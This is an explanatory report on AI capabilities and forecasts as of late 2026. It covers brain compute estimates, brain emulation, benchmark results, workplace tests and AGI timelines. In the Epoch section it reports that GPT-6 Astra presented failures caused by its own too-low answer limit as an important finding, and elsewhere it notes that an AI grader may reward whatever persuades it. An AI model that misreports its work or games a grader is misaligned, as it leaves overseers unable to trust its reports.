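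The energy limit is based on Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on 20 watts, which is enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, a computer with the same power cannot exceed that many FLOP/s. The limit is not certain, because the brain may not use anything like FLOPs, and a computer can in theory do long calculations while erasing very little.

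All these figures estimate how much would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, when a better design might need fewer. His central estimate is reasonable for planning, but it would not be surprising if it were off by a factor of 100 in either direction.

### Why a fast enough chip is not enough

One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use. That matches Carlsmith's central estimate, and a hundred H100s match the top of his range. The cluster that trained Grok 4 was about 200 times faster than those hundred chips.

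Memory makes the comparison less flattering. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Storing a single byte for each of the brain's synapses would take between 1,250 and 12,500 of these chips, although one of them could do the arithmetic. Carlsmith's estimates assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data around fast enough. (A program that works differently from the brain may not need to store anything for each synapse.)

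The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that fast hardware achieves little without the right software. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Yet forty years after the map was published, nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations.

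AI developers avoid this problem by training their programs instead of copying an animal, but training a program takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took 10^19 FLOP, a billion times more, to train.

Better measurements of the brain would not necessarily reveal how it processes information. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulation of an old microprocessor, the 6502. They could observe and alter every part of it, but the techniques did not reveal how the chip processes information.

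### A lifetime of learning and a training run

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate very roughly that language models learn 100,000 times less efficiently than people, measured by the computing used. The calculation divides two numbers:

- A person's learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, a figure they credit to Cotra. It equals 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years.
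- A model as capable as a person takes about 10^29 FLOP to train.

The second number, 10^29 FLOP, is a guess about a future model. MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed that training compute would keep growing at its historical rate up to a model called GPT-6, and supposed for the sake of argument that this model would match a person. OpenAI has since released a model with that name, but 10^29 is not a measurement of its training compute. Grok 4's training used about as much compute as 500 human lifetimes. If a model trained with 10^27 FLOP matched a person, the gap would be 1,000-fold instead of 100,000-fold.

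The estimate for humans is no more certain. Carlsmith's range for the brain implies that a lifetime's computing is between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, and Cotra's lifetime anchor started from about 10^27. With Cotra's figure, the gap to 10^29 would shrink to 100-fold. People probably do learn with less computing than current models, but the 100,000-fold gap is only an illustration.

The difference in text is larger and depends less on guesswork. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 130 million words, or 175 million tokens, by the age of 18. A model trained on 50 trillion tokens, which is within Patel's range for leading models, is trained on nearly 300,000 times as much. If the child also reads as many words as it hears, the ratio only halves.

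The difference is smaller in games. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000, or 45 times fewer. AlphaGo Zero also became stronger than any human player, so some of its extra games went toward skill beyond the human level.

Comparing a child's learning with a model's training may leave out much of what made the child's learning possible, because evolution had already shaped the newborn's brain. Cotra's evolution anchor, an estimate of the computation done over the course of evolution, is 10^41 FLOP, or 10^17 times the computation in a human lifetime. If even a tiny part of that counts as training, people no longer look efficient. But Kurzweil estimates that the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of information about the brain, while the words a child hears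 by age 18 would fill several hundred million bytes as plain text. So the genome has room for good learning rules, a useful starting structure and some instincts, but not for much of what an adult knows. Evolution may well explain why people learn so efficiently, but a developer wouldn't necessarily have to repeat the whole evolutionary search to get a similar result.

Children also learn from much more than words. By Moravec's count, one optic nerve signals 10 million edges and movements a second. Over 18 years of 16-hour days, that makes about 4 × 10^15 signals, about 75 times the number of tokens in a 50-trillion-token training set. But most of these signals are nearly identical to the ones just before, and people blind from birth learn to speak and reason, so sight alone can't account for the gap. Being able to choose what to try next and find out what happens may matter more than how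 much children take in.

A third difference is breadth. No person knows medicine, law, programming and dozens of languages as well as a leading model does. If covering the same subjects took 1,000 specialists, their combined learning would take 10^27 FLOP, twice what Grok 4's training used. That comparison is too favorable to the model, because most of each specialist's learning repeats what the others learned as children. But it shows that much of a model's training goes into knowledge that no single job requires. Breadth does less to explain why a model needs so many examples within one subject.

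The brain's size partly explains how people learn from so little data. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that, by the rules developers use for neural networks, a network as large as the brain should learn from about 10,000 times more data than a person ever gets. But Patel calculates that size alone can reduce the need for data only about 8.5-fold, so most of the brain's advantage must come from something else, such as better learning rules or better-chosen experience.

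The gap is a rough measure of how much room software has to improve. If software efficiency triples every year, closing a 100,000-fold gap takes about ten and a half years; if it grows 10-fold a year, closing the gap takes five. Software could also become more efficient than the brain. Unlike artificial networks, the brain cannot reuse one set of connections in many places, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the best possible methods to be far more efficient than it is.

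### Copying a brain instead

A brain emulation would remove the need to discover how people learn, because it would copy the machinery that does the learning. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out a roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008, when the idea was largely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, reviews what has happened since.

They adopt the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain, and an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, the model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would recall the event or say it didn't remember.

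The work has four stages:

- Recording: researchers measure the activity of neurons in a living animal, with electrodes or with proteins that glow when a neuron is active.
- Mapping: after the animal's death they preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice. Software then traces every neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. The finished wiring map is called a connectome.
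- Modelling: programmers write equations for each neuron and synapse, and adjust them until the model reproduces the recorded activity.
- Validation: they check the model against recordings they did not use in fitting it, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body to compare its behaviour with the animal's.

How far each stage has got depends heavily on the size of the brain:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | Most advanced model |
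|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | Complete, for about ten animals | About half | Basic crawling, without learning |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete, for both sexes | Tens of thousands | Responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain, partly corrected | About 1 million | Cortex with nearly 10 million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain, mostly uncorrected | Small samples in patients | 86 billion simple neurons with estimated wiring |

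Research on the worm shows that a wiring map alone does not fully explain how a nervous system works. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe, one team activated the worm's neurons with light and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not flow as the map predicted, because some travel as chemicals outside the synapses. The worm also bends and twists so much that no one has recorded all its neurons while it crawls. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm reproduces the worm's zigzag movement, but the model's synapses never change, so it cannot learn.

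In September 2026, Google and its partners published the largest brain map so far, a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. Researchers at Berkeley had already used a female fly's connectome, or wiring map, in 2024 to model all 140,000 neurons in its brain. When they sent simulated sugar signals to the model's taste neurons, the resulting activity resembled recordings from real flies. According to Schons, though, most of the virtual brain was silenced so that it would not interfere, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

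In 2026, the company Eon Systems claimed to have produced the first full emulation of a fly's brain in a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company used the Berkeley model and plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

### A worm that walks like a fly

Eon's video of the virtual fly walking doesn't by itself show that the copied brain works. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) made a simulated fly walk like a real one using the worm's 302 neurons in place of a fly's brain. They fed the neurons readings from 148 sensors on the simulated fly through random connections, and trained a separate artificial network to turn the neurons' output into commands for six legs. A worm has no legs, and it has fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs.

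All the learning took place in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's neurons. Lifelike movement is therefore very little evidence that a model has copied a brain. A better test is whether the model predicts what happens when an experimenter switches particular neurons on or off.

According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon also trained networks to connect its fly's parts and had not published enough detail for outsiders to tell how much the real wiring contributed. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and lead author of the Berkeley model, agreed that Eon's fly was not a full copy of a real one and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

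### What holds emulation back

Computing is the smallest obstacle. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a 2025 simulation of a mouse cortex with 26 billion synapses, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. A year earlier, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. Their model ran 120 times slower than real time, mainly because the chips had to wait for data from one another. The team estimated the model's wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, but MRI is far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of what it should have.

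Schons estimates that a human emulation with very simple neurons would need about 10^19 FLOP/s and 20,000 graphics chips. That is 10,000 times Carlsmith's central figure, so copying the brain's machinery may take far more computing than doing its work some other way. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post, assumes more realistic neurons and estimates 10,000 to 40,000 H100s per emulation, mostly for memory. It cites a forecast that the world would have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, that would be enough to run 2,000 emulated people. If a program needed only 10^15 FLOP/s and little memory, the same chips could run 40 million copies of it.

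Scanning is a larger obstacle, but mostly one of cost. Mapping the first worm cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Correcting the map of a mouse's brain costs around $1,000 per neuron, because mouse neurons are larger and branch more. To map a human brain for a billion dollars, the whole process would have to cost about one cent per neuron.

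The cost of mapping a brain is falling quickly. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that human corrections alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Since then Google has released software that cuts this labour about 80-fold. Researchers can also now swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show its synapses. Schons now thinks a mouse map is possible in about five years for $100 million. A human brain is much larger, and the forum post estimates that scanning one in a year would take 16,000 microscopes.

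The shortage of biological data is harder to fix with money. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, names it as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Researchers can record a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second. Recording every human neuron 200 times a second would take 860,000 times as much capacity. According to the summary, capacity to gather data has grown about fivefold a decade, and at that rate the gap would take some 85 years to close. Physical limits may prevent it from ever closing, because light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

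Researchers hope to work out how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which they can study in dead tissue for as long as they like. They plan to learn the rules that relate structure to activity in worms, fish and flies, where they can measure both, and then apply those rules to larger brains. Nobody has yet shown that this works, even in the small animals.

The rules by which synapses change are the least understood part. Without them, an emulation might think plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new lasting memories or learn a job. The forum post explains that these rules are hard to measure because imaging a synapse in enough detail destroys it, so no one can image the same synapse before and after an animal learns something.

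### When a human emulation might arrive

In the clearest dated forecast, Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. The first human emulation would combine data from many brains, so it would not have any particular person's memories or personality.

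A literal emulation by the early 2040s would therefore have to arrive before the optimistic date given by someone who has spent a year studying the problem. Schons doubts that AI will speed things up enough, because much of the work is handling tissue, and the chemistry determines how long that takes. The forum post reaches the same conclusion and predicts that human-level AI will come first, probably within five to ten years. It estimates that even a superintelligent AI would then need at least six months, and more likely over a year, to produce the first human emulation.

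## How much of human cognition software matched by late 2026

Software can do people's work without copying a brain. By late 2026, AI had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, but it could not do the everyday work of a small research institute to the standard the institute expects of its staff.

### Proofs, programs and unfamiliar games

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly nine decades.

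Proofs suit AI because a program can check them. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a valid proof on each independent attempt, 500 attempts give a 99.3% chance of at least one success, and the program can identify it. For a model with a 1% chance of writing a sound business plan, 500 attempts help little, because somebody still has to work out which plan is sound. Developers can therefore use more computing power to raise success rates in mathematics in a way that doesn't work for many other jobs.

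Software can also carry out long programming projects. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer gave Claude Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design an operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself and other helpers for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage, windows and login screen. It is a prototype, and starting up is much easier than running reliably for years.

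ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing how well a model learns. It puts the player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, Greg Kamradt of the foundation says the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

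That score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. According to the software company MindStudio, the setup preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next, and OpenAI's launch chart compared the result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on an adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Even the scores on the standard setup are far above those from March. They show that models can work out the rules of a small, unfamiliar environment, though ARC Prize cautions that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

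### How the time horizon works

METR's time horizon tries to put tasks of very different kinds on one scale. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a collection of software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve to show how the models' success rate falls as the human time rises. In simplified form, the curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

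Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time), and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

METR first measured a doubling time of seven months, or growth of about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, summarises a revision with more long tasks and fewer flawed ones. The horizon doubled about every four months among models released in 2024 and 2025, and about every three among those from 2025 alone, which is roughly 10-fold growth a year. Tadepalli's doubling time of 131 days, for models since 2023, is slightly longer.

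The post offers three explanations: models may max out such benchmarks without becoming generally capable, the fast pace may be temporary, or human-level AI may arrive in the late 2020s. Its writer expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Commenters pointed out that the 80% horizon had not accelerated as clearly as the 50% horizon, and one reported that some METR staff thought measurement noise had inflated the latest 50% figures.

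### Naam's objection

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares these benchmark horizons with how models perform on real research work at AI companies. At Google, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure was 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmark scores would have predicted about six hours at Google (41 times as long) and about nine hours at OpenAI (33 times as long).

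METR's task lengths measure how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and METR notes that someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers know their own projects well, so a nine-hour METR task might take one of them less than an hour. That would shrink the 33-fold gap to a factor of about three. Naam is right that a nine-hour benchmark horizon does not mean an agent can take over a nine-hour assignment, but much of the discrepancy comes from METR's choice to time programmers who don't already know the project.

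His stronger claim is that the horizon on real work is growing more slowly. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. Between March and October 2026, agents' success without human help doubled on tasks of two to four hours and nearly tripled on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to each month's pair of rates, with the tasks placed at the middle of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, gives these horizons:

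| Month | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure for the 80% horizon agrees with Naam's 16 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. So the trend looks fast or slow depending on how much reliability the job requires. If both rates continued, agents would succeed at half of month-long tasks in 2029 but would not succeed at 80% of them until 2041.

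The second date is unreliable. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 14% instead of 13%, the same calculation would give 2032. Seven months of data are enough to show that reliability lags behind, but not to estimate how long it will take to catch up, especially since the mix of delegated tasks may have changed over that period.

Still, in an internal OpenAI poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer who used a model from 2024. Others complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that needs close review.

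### Work without an answer key

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including designing graphics and planning research. Employees grade the results against a list of what they would expect from a colleague, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in an October round.

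A careful beginner would have avoided some of the failures. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. But Fable 5.1 usually got one simple charting task right the first time, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

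Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

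Scores are much lower on some other tests of office work, partly because these tests count only complete successes. In June, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, released a set of 91 tasks from simulated projects, with the information scattered across thousands of emails, transcripts and other files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, satisfied every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models overlooked relevant files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

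A fairly capable model can still have a low rate of complete success. If a task has 20 independent requirements and a model has an 84% chance of meeting each one, it meets all of them about 3% of the time. Raising the 84% to 97% would raise the rate of complete success to 54%. The share of tasks that AI can finish could therefore stay low for years and then climb quickly, without any sudden improvement in the models.

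*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test, GDPx, with 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, biology and law, chosen because advanced AI should be most valuable there. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* puts the best score in early November at 12%, with nearly every model at zero in finance and law. In one finance task, the model has to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. Safety filters blocked some answers in biology, security and alignment, so those scores understate what the models could do.

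AI has improved faster at freelance work, though from a low base. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and people judge whether a paying client would accept the result. The best agent in the original test succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more. However, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in this index and similar ones are well defined and fairly self-contained. A model could score highly on them and still be unable to do a whole job, since much of a job is finding out what needs doing.

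### Bodies and experience

Moravec expected computers to master hand-eye coordination and social interaction last, by the late 2040s. Robots still lag behind theorem provers, but general-purpose models have begun to control them. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. A simulation leaves out much of the friction and breakage of a real workplace. Mowshowitz also describes an Anthropic video in which robots controlled by Fable 5.2 solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap.

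Anthropic says Fable 5.2 improved even at robot tasks it was not specifically trained on. Skill seems to have carried over from other subjects, which is some evidence against Reed's view that AI needs records of each occupation before it can master that occupation. It is weaker evidence about law or management, where no simulator immediately shows whether an action worked.

Models have progressed less at learning on the job. Epoch AI built a test around *Earthborne Rangers*, a cooperative card game with a long story. It scores each model by how many of 21 objectives the model achieves and compares it with average and top human players. The July 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reports little evidence that models learn from experience in the game.

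That seems to conflict with ARC-AGI-3, where models discover rules quickly. The most likely explanation is that a model can keep all of a short game in its working text, while a longer game, or an employee's far longer first year, requires it to decide which lessons to keep and then use them much later. The ARC scores are consistent with this, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost 30 points lower on the standard setup.

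### The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks

In Epoch's October round, Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that require judgement or learning a pattern from examples.

GPT-6 Astra shows a starker contrast with mathematics, scoring 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, but 65% on Epoch's office work. Mowshowitz finds that its successor solves extremely hard problems and is good at producing work that automatic graders score highly, but has trouble identifying what the user wanted. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's findings that Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable with fewer restrictions, cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

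Training is a plausible cause, because reinforcement learning helps least with tasks whose results can't be checked reliably. If developers use an AI grader for these tasks, training may reward whatever persuades the grader.

It is less clear that the gap is growing. It probably grew among OpenAI's models between September and November, since GPT-6.2 Astra contributed to new mathematics while its score on Epoch's work stayed at 65%. But Anthropic's score on the same work rose by 17 points between the October and November rounds, though that comparison is only rough if Epoch changed the tasks in between. Scores on mathematics benchmarks are also close to the maximum, so a chart of test scores could show the gap closing even while research-level mathematics pulled further ahead.

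Checkability also explains only part of the pattern. Programs can check much of software engineering, yet GPT-6 Astra was weaker there than in mathematics. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 170 for mathematics and 164 for software on Epoch AI's scale, while Fable 5.1 scored 167 for software. Long projects can be checkable too. MirrorCode, introduced in the June 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, has models rebuild 25 real programs without seeing their source code. Open-ended work usually combines a vague goal, scattered information, and the risk that a single mistake will spoil the result.

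Whether this counts as human-level AI depends on how much of that work the definition includes. Ethan Mollick defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there. He had it write six games for a small light-up keyboard that has no public programming instructions, and it succeeded the first time. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most actual jobs, which are only partly done on a computer. Bengio and colleagues' definition covers almost all cognitive tasks, and no 2026 model was close to meeting it.

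### What can change in six months

The jump on ARC-AGI-3 took six months, from March to September, which is too short for better chips to explain much of it. At the yearly rates measured for recent years, the main inputs would have grown like this:

| Input | Growth in a year | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Total computing capacity | 2.6-fold | 1.6-fold |
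| Compute for the largest training runs | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| Software efficiency, Ho and colleagues' rate | 3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Software efficiency, Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |

Spending could have contributed much more than chip design, especially because a developer that opens a large data centre may be able to multiply its training compute at once. The newsletter Latent Space calls GPT-6 Astra the first "Stargate" model, after OpenAI's programme of giant data centres. It also calls the model "lightly looped", which presumably means that it passes information through some layers more than once. If both descriptions are right, the model combined new hardware with a new design, and it is impossible to tell from its scores which mattered more.

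A jump in test scores can also exaggerate the change in ability. If most levels of a game are about equally hard, a small gain in ability can take a model from solving almost none of them to solving nearly all. Ordinary growth in training compute and software would together raise effective compute about 3.5- to 6-fold in six months, which might be enough to produce such a jump. Developers could also have prepared their models with similar games once the benchmark was public.

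Some recent gains are easier to credit to software. The same model scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with one test setup and 100% with another, so the difference did not come from new chips or further training. Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's robot score, yet it costs less and produces text up to 30% faster. A much larger model is therefore an unlikely explanation, although Anthropic could have spent more on training or cut its profit margin. Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports that the model scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at operating a computer and took about half as long per task.

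Neither hardware nor software alone explains the acceleration in METR's time horizon. *METR Time Horizons* argues that heavy use of reinforcement learning probably caused it, because the horizon began to grow 10-fold a year while compute kept growing 3- to 4-fold. Developers had previously spent little compute on reinforcement learning, so they could increase that spending very quickly without increasing the total as fast. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, its compute can grow only as fast as the total does. The post therefore predicts a return to the old seven-month doubling time. If this is right, a software discovery gave developers a better use for compute, but further gains from it would again depend on how much compute they could buy.

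Researchers disagree in a similar way about what explains Anthropic's recent progress. Naam reports that METR estimates the company's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and that AI's help with research likely explains most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

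### What the remaining failures have in common

Too little computing power while the model is working explains few of these failures. Claude Fable 5 completed only 3% of the simulated office projects despite costing more than $31 per task, compared with about four cents for the cheapest model. GPT-6 Astra could have traced the empty results to its own answer limit without more computing power. More compute during training might have helped, but Patel's calculation suggests that size alone cannot close the gap with people.

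Missing data better explains the failures in finance and law, where the files experts work from are usually private. It may also explain why models misjudge what makes a research finding important, because published papers show the ideas that worked and rarely why researchers abandoned the others. If so, the failures should disappear one occupation at a time, as Reed expects. The chart-making task that Epoch handed over fits that pattern.

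The cluttered graphic is harder to blame on missing data, because Fable 5.1 was given plenty of examples of the style and did not learn from them what a designer would. Together with the card-game result, this looks like a weakness in how models learn, which critics of current methods predicted. Yet if Anthropic trained the next model on thousands of expert-graded charts, that model might produce a better graphic without any improvement in the learning method, and an outside tester who saw only the higher score could not tell why it had risen.

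To separate the two, researchers could give models a new kind of work that is in no training set, with the same instruction and practice as a new employee, and measure how much they improve over several weeks. If they improved as fast as people, Patel's main objection would be much weaker. If they failed until a developer trained them on that kind of work, each new skill would still depend on human effort, and faster chips would do little to reduce the need for it. ARC-AGI-3 is a version of this test that lasts minutes or hours, and the card game is a longer version, but neither is enough like a job to settle the question.

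## What dates forecasters give, and how earlier dates held up

No test yet measures how close software is to human cognition as a whole, so forecasters either ask people for a date or extend a trend. AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers in October 2023, writing to nearly everyone who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those with working addresses.

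Some respondents had to date "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others had to date the full automation of labour, when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Two earlier surveys had used nearly the same questions:

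| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two events should fall close together. Researchers surveyed in 2023 put them 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before answering the occupation question, respondents had to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of jobs that are hard to automate.

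Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. People put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, in 2040, when asked to name the year, but 34 years away, in 2057, when asked for the probability by fixed years. The survey is therefore too imprecise to support the early 2040s over the late 2050s.

### Panels and platforms in 2026

The newest expert forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys them every month, along with superforecasters. In April and May 2026 the institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost at most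 five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert sees an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

Those dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying through gives about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and even odds only in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because medians from separate questions need not multiply.)

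Forecasting what a panel will agree on also differs from forecasting the event. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a related problem with another LEAP question, about the share of panelists who would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects the panel to be unanimous either way. The forecaster's median for that share is then 0%, which a reader might mistake for the probability of rapid progress. The LEAP team corrected its wording but maintained that the major findings stand.

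Forecasters on the public platform Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that in February 2026 these forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Their definition requires general robotic skill, which is hard, but not the ability to complete long projects or develop new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still fail at most remote jobs. The forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* found a similar date among national security professionals. Their median best guess was 2032, and they were 90% confident of AGI by 2040.

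Much of the spread comes from what each group was dating:

| What has to happen | Whose forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A computer passes the Turing test | Kurzweil | 2029 |
| AI meets four conditions, including robotics | Metaculus, 2026 | 2033 |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| AI beats strong professionals in every desk job | LEAP experts, 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
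| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

### Extrapolating from programmers' speed

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing, and that such a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one. FutureSearch (2025), which worked on the same forecast, expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long to arrive as the project's own forecasters expected.

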